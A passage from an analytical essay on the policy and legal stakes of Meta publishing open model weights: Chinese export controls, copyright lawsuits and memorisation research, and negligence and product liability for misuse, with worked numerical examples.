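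The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Half a year is long enough to fix many software flaws, especially with the closed model's help, but much too short for the biological defences that Amodei has in mind.

The forecast could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that another company publishes an equal model six months after Meta would have done, and a 10% chance that nobody does so for two years. Over those two years, stopping Meta would on average delay the public release of such a model by

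0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 24 = 7.8 months.

If Beijing started refusing licences and the chance of a rival release fell to 30%, the average would be

0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 24 = 18.6 months.

These probabilities are invented, but they show why the Chinese draft matters to a decision about Meta. Before October, an American official could reasonably assume that Chinese companies would keep publishing as long as it suited them commercially. Now the Chinese government may be able to block a release, and nobody outside that government knows when it would do so.

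The argument is also partly circular, because Moonshot could defend its next release by pointing to Meta, just as Meta can point to Moonshot. If each company would hold back a dangerous model as long as the other did, both are wrong to say that their own restraint would change nothing.

### What a Chinese halt would change

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Meta would have stronger reasons both to release weights and to withhold them. Businesses that wanted to run a new model on their own machines would have fewer options, so an open Muse model could attract many of them and bring in more hosting fees. But Meta could also charge more for a closed model if customers no longer got a new free alternative every few months. It would also have a weaker political case for releasing weights, because it could no longer say that America needs open releases to keep up with China's.

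Meta would perhaps keep publishing models it had already surpassed and take longer over each one. Kimi K3 and the other published Chinese models would remain available but become outdated. After a year without new Chinese models, Meta's release might well be the most capable open model, and the comparison that made Muse Spark Open look safe would no longer help justify the release.

A halt to Chinese releases would remove one of the main objections in Washington to restricting American releases, which is that customers would switch to Chinese models. Some officials would probably see a chance for American models to take over the market instead. American companies that had built products on Chinese models would want replacements, which would add to the pressure for more American releases.

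Beijing could also impose a partial halt, sharing weights privately with friendly governments while barring companies from releasing them publicly. The Commerce Ministry has already promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint projects and shared technology. A partial halt would keep the newest models from most American businesses for a while, but each additional recipient would make a leak more likely. It also would not affect any models that China trained in secret for its own army, which are the ones Dario Amodei fears most.

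### A joint limit

The two governments have been talking about AI safety, but no public account of the talks mentions a limit on publishing weights. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that they have made progress on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to The News' *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*, the governments set up a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI in September. In its answers on the draft, China's Commerce Ministry said it wanted to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it. That aim could cover an agreement on open weights, but it could also cover many weaker agreements.

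The Chinese draft, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An agreement between the United States and China based on that threshold would currently put the United States at a disadvantage, because no released Chinese model is estimated to come near it. A limit of 2 trillion parameters would instead put China at a disadvantage, because it would cover Kimi K3 but not Muse Spark Open. The two governments would do better to agree on tests of what a model can do after someone has trained away its refusals. They would then have to agree on who runs the tests, and neither is likely to give the other an unreleased model.

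Compliance would be easier to check than under most arms agreements, because anyone can see when a company posts weights, even though inspectors can't easily tell what it is training inside a data centre. Each government would also need the power to stop its own companies before they release weights. The licensing rules in the draft catalogue would give Beijing much of that power. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give Washington similar power if Congress passed the bill.

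## Lawsuits over copyright and harm

Authors, publishers and victims of crime can sue a developer without waiting for a government to act. Copyright owners have a more direct way to stop a release, because a judge can order a company to stop distributing illegal copies and destroy them. People harmed by someone who misused published weights can usually ask only for money, and would struggle to prove the developer was to blame. Neither kind of lawsuit is known to have kept any of Meta's weights private.

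### Kadrey v. Meta

In 2023 a group of authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California for training Llama on their books without permission. They also claimed that the Llama models were themselves illegal adaptations of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria called that claim "nonsensical" in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2023). He dismissed every claim Meta had challenged, which left only the claim that Meta had copied the books for training.

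Meta didn't deny copying them. It relied on fair use, an American defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He found Meta's purpose "highly transformative" because people read a novel for pleasure but use Llama to edit emails or write code.

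The effect on the market mattered most, and the authors argued it badly. They said Llama could repeat their books, but Meta's expert, using prompts designed to extract training text, never got it to produce more than 50 tokens from any book. They also said they had lost fees for licensing their books as training data, but Chhabria held that copyright doesn't entitle them to that market. He thought they might have won by showing that models will flood the market with competing books, especially romance and spy novels, but they barely raised the point and offered no evidence for it.

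The ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued, and Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had rejected the argument that competition from AI-generated books harms authors, comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria replied that no schoolchild can produce countless rival works. He is surely right about the economics, but copyright normally protects authors from copying, not from new competitors, so an appeals court might side with Alsup. In June 2026 the authors in Chhabria's case asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

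### The pirated downloads

Meta first tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But publishers seldom held the necessary rights. In spring 2023, after staff took the question to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers copyrighted works for free. It later downloaded Anna's Archive, a larger shadow library. The plaintiffs put the total at 116.3 terabytes, according to Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026).

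Meta used BitTorrent, which by default uploads pieces of a file to other people while it downloads the rest. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the uploading once a download had finished, but apparently it didn't prevent uploading during the download. Copying a book and distributing it are separate infringements, so Meta's victory on training didn't settle the claim that it had distributed books.

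Meta now says that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of downloading for a fair use, and that Anna's Archive offered its data in bulk only through torrents (TorrentFreak's *Uploading Pirated Books via BitTorrent Qualifies as Fair Use, Meta Argues*). Publishers in related cases tried to disprove this by asking how OpenAI and Anthropic had set up their own BitTorrent software. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused the request, reasoning that an expert could test the software Meta used (Van der Sar, *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*). In September he ordered Meta to hand over the commands its staff typed on the servers, which may show whether anyone changed the upload settings.

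On 19 October 2026 Hixson also ordered Meta to name everyone who took part in the decision to use torrents. Meta had described the decision as a technical choice made by consensus. An internal log entry records a decision to avoid torrents for a download from Anna's Archive, because sharing the files with outsiders would not be legally right. The entry suggests that at least one employee saw the legal problem and thought there was another way to get the files.

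In March 2026 Chhabria let the Kadrey authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement. In November he removed the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner as their interim class counsel, according to Weld's *Judge Removes Boies Schiller As Class Counsel In AI Case* (2026). A related case by the magazine publisher Entrepreneur Media should reach trial first, on 3 May 2027, and on 25 February he will hear motions that could decide claims without a trial, according to *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) by PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases.

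Five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow also sued Meta and Zuckerberg in May 2026, alleging that he had "personally authorized and actively encouraged the infringement" (CBS News' *Publishers, author Scott Turow accuse Meta and Mark Zuckerberg of training AI*). A court has since moved their case from New York to California, where they want Chhabria to hear it (PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge*, 2026). On 19 October, another 231 authors filed four suits against Meta over Llama and Muse. They allege that in 2025 Meta bought and scanned printed books to train Muse Spark, in an effort called Project Vellum (PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse*, 2026). This claim may be the weaker part of their case, because Alsup held that Anthropic could scan books it had bought.

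### What Anthropic paid

Alsup distinguished between training on lawfully acquired books, which he considered fair use, and keeping millions of pirated ones in a permanent library, which he did not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. A federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) puts the number of eligible works at about 482,000. Before legal fees, that comes to

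$1.5 billion ÷ 482,000 ≈ $3,100 per work.

A court can award statutory damages, which don't depend on proof of the owner's actual loss, of $750 to $30,000 per work. The upper limit rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If Meta were liable for the same number of works as Anthropic, the range would be very wide:

| Amount per work | Total for 482,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $0.36 billion |
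| $3,100 (Anthropic's settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum for wilful infringement) | $72.3 billion |

In 2026, Meta will spend more than $1.5 billion on data centres and equipment every five days. An award worth more than a third of its 2025 revenue is very unlikely. Even a large award would be for past copying, and Meta could pay it and keep publishing weights. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that copyright rulings would stop the technology, and noted that Meta expected generative AI to bring in at least $460 billion over ten years. Hixson's October order disclosed that Meta had licensed training material from Fox Corporation, so it can evidently buy some of what it needs.

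The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models. Anthropic had told the court that it hadn't trained any commercially released model on those files. Meta can't say that it trained Llama without pirated files, so its opponents have more reason to ask for an order against the models themselves.

### Whether weights contain copies

Such an order would depend on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it is tiny unless the model is confident about nearly all of them. At 90% per token it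 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the test until the end of the book. As a check, they tested books published after Meta had trained the models and found nothing close to that threshold except standard copyright notices and famous quotations.

Most models had memorised very little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, the middle-sized version of Meta's 2024 model, had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Cooper and colleagues got it to write out nearly all of the Harry Potter book from only the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D".

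This is compatible with Chhabria's finding that Llama couldn't reproduce the plaintiffs' books, since the researchers also found little of most of those books, though they found more of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They also tested versions that simply continue a text, without the further training Meta used to stop its models from repeating protected works. That training may satisfy a court when the model is closed, but it is less convincing for an open model because anyone can use the version without it.

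If openly released weights contain a copy of Harry Potter, each download may distribute another copy. Hugging Face recorded 105,029 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025 alone, and Cooper and colleagues offer a million as a conservative guess at the total. The number of downloads would matter more to the fair-use defence than to statutory damages, which are awarded per infringed work, not per copy. A closed developer can argue that any copy in the weights is an internal step toward harmless answers. Meta, however, gives any such copy to the public as part of its product, so the rulings that excuse internal copying fit its position less well.

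American courts have not accepted this argument so far. But when Judge Chhabria rejected an early version of it in 2023, the plaintiffs hadn't identified any output that resembled their books. A plaintiff who owned the copyright in one of the heavily memorised books would have much better evidence.

### Munich and London

European courts reached opposite conclusions within a week in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT repeated almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court held that the weights contained copies of the lyrics, and that a European exception for analysing large amounts of text didn't cover storing them this way. It ordered OpenAI to stop and to pay damages. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which could still be appealed.

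In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its open image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported by letting people in Britain download them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file can be an infringing copy, but ruled that these weights were not one because they didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only on narrow trademark points, and in December the judge gave it permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

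The two courts had different evidence. OpenAI's model produced the lyrics on request, while the evidence before Smith indicated that the model in her case didn't store the pictures. A court that followed the Munich reasoning and accepted Cooper and colleagues' results would probably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains Harry Potter but not most other books. The London case is closer to a release of weights in one respect, because it involved public downloads. If Getty wins its appeal, a company that publishes weights worldwide could be liable in Britain for training it did elsewhere.

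### Orders to stop distribution or destroy copies

American judges can forbid further infringement and, in a final judgment, order the destruction of infringing copies, but they don't do so automatically. Under *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent decision, a plaintiff who wants a permanent ban has to show an injury that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours a ban, and that a ban wouldn't harm the public interest. Chhabria expects that a company that loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence, and will have to stop only if it can't or won't.

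A judge would probably hesitate to ban a model with many legitimate uses just because it had memorised a few novels. If the model is closed, the judge could instead order the developer to filter out answers that repeat the books. Meta can't add a filter to other people's copies of its open models, and retraining a model without certain books is expensive. The judge might therefore have to bar distribution of an open model's weights altogether to stop the distribution of a book it had memorised.

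A court order would work best before release, but copyright owners would struggle to get one then because they can't test weights they don't have and may not know which books the developer used. The Kadrey authors never asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that applies while a case continues. The 231 authors sued over Muse four days after Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

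A court order issued after release would bind Meta and anyone acting with it, but it wouldn't retrieve private copies. The order could cost Meta the hosting fees and prevent it from building new products on that model, which might make the company more careful about what it trains on next. Meta might also keep a model closed if its lawyers thought the copyright risk came mainly from distributing the weights.

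### Negligence in an invented attack

Suppose a developer publishes a model, and a gang trains away its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's network. The systems fail for a week. The hospital loses $30 million in income, and a patient dies because it can't treat her in time. Nobody can find the gang, so the patient's family and the hospital sue the developer for negligence.

The family would first have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts usually impose this duty on a person whose actions create a risk of physical injury, but seldom require anyone to control a stranger's behaviour. The developer would argue that the gang members were strangers it had no duty to control, and the family would reply that they are suing over the release, which was the developer's own act.

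The family would then have to prove a breach, meaning that the developer was careless. A well-known American test asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the developer could have given hospitals' security teams the model two months early, at a cost of $5 million. This would have cut the chance of such an attack from 3% to 1%, and an attack would do $400 million of damage to everyone it affected. The expected saving is

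(0.03 − 0.01) × $400 million = $8 million,

so skipping the precaution was careless. In a real case, both sides' experts would dispute every number. A company that had fine-tuned its own model to look for dangers, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would have evidence of care, but if it found a danger and published anyway, the same tests would help the family.

Causation would probably be the hardest step. The family must show that, more likely than not, the patient would have lived if the developer hadn't been careless. If the gang had a 60% chance of succeeding with an open model already available, the developer wins on this point even if it was careless. If the chance was 10%, because no earlier model could do this, the family has a good argument. This test measures marginal risk after the event. Liability therefore falls most heavily on the first company to release a model with a new dangerous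 capability, and hardly at all on those that follow. The family would also have to prove which model the gang used.

The developer would argue that the gang's crime, rather than the release, was the legal cause. That defence usually fails if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Meta's 2025 safety framework described an automated break-in at a large company, so Meta would find it hard to call a similar attack unforeseeable. Judges may still be reluctant to hold the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible for a crime. Congress protected gun manufacturers from many such lawsuits in 2005, but it hasn't given AI developers similar protection.

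Finally, the plaintiffs need a kind of damage that negligence law covers. It covers a death, but it may not cover the hospital's lost income, because the "economic loss" doctrine limits claims for purely financial harm. Chhabria cited the doctrine when he dismissed the Kadrey authors' negligence claim in 2023. The hospital could try to show physical damage to its equipment, but it might get nothing even if the family won.

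### Product liability

Product liability can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness. In the United States, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that a free file is a product, that it was defective when the developer released it, and that the gang's changes don't excuse the developer. They might argue that refusals that are easy to remove are a design defect. The developer would reply that no known open model has refusals that reliably survive fine-tuning, so no safer design was available short of keeping the weights private.

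The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It lets courts presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced just because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. But anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others can count as its manufacturer, so someone who removes a model's refusals and reposts it might qualify.

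The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project should qualify for this exclusion. Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't, because Meta seems to expect hosting fees. Muse Glimmer is harder to judge, since Meta gives it away but to promote its business. The directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't apply to the current version of either model. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it would help the patient's family but not the hospital.

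Two bills in Congress, neither of which has passed, would change when people can sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced that June, would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors and other professionals use their models, if the developers publish certain technical information. It would give developers little protection if a criminal used their model in an attack.

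No court is known to have held a developer liable for a crime or injury caused by someone who misused its published weights. The nearest cases involve services that companies ran themselves. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character Technologies over a chatbot that her son had used before his death. That company could see the conversations and change the chatbot, unlike a developer that has published its weights.

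### Too little deterrence or too much

Supporters of liability argue that it makes a company count harm to others as one of its own costs. The company knows more about its model than any regulator does, so it can decide for itself whether to test longer, remove dangerous data or keep the weights private. Liability works reasonably well for harms that are common, provable and small enough that the company can pay the damages.

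It works badly for a catastrophe. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $10 billion. The victims have a 25% chance of proving their case, and the company can pay at most $200 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its expected bill is

0.01 × 0.25 × $200 billion = $0.5 billion,

or 5% of the expected harm. A company that hoped to earn $1 billion from the release would go ahead. Insurance wouldn't close the gap, because insurers are unlikely to cover losses that could bankrupt them too.

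Liability can also deter releases that would do more good than harm, even if courts never make mistakes. Suppose a release would bring users $3 billion in benefits and cause $1 billion in expected harm, but the developer would earn only $200 million because it gives the model away. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would keep the weights private, and society would lose $2 billion in net benefits. This problem is worse for open models because a closed developer can charge for more of the benefit. A university or small company might also withhold a harmless model because it couldn't afford to defend a lawsuit.

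The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy for the first problem. Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, so that a company would pay for the larger risk while it still could. He would also require developers to carry insurance. The idea makes sense for a closed model whose developer can see what went wrong, but less sense for open weights, because the smaller attacks would be hard to trace.
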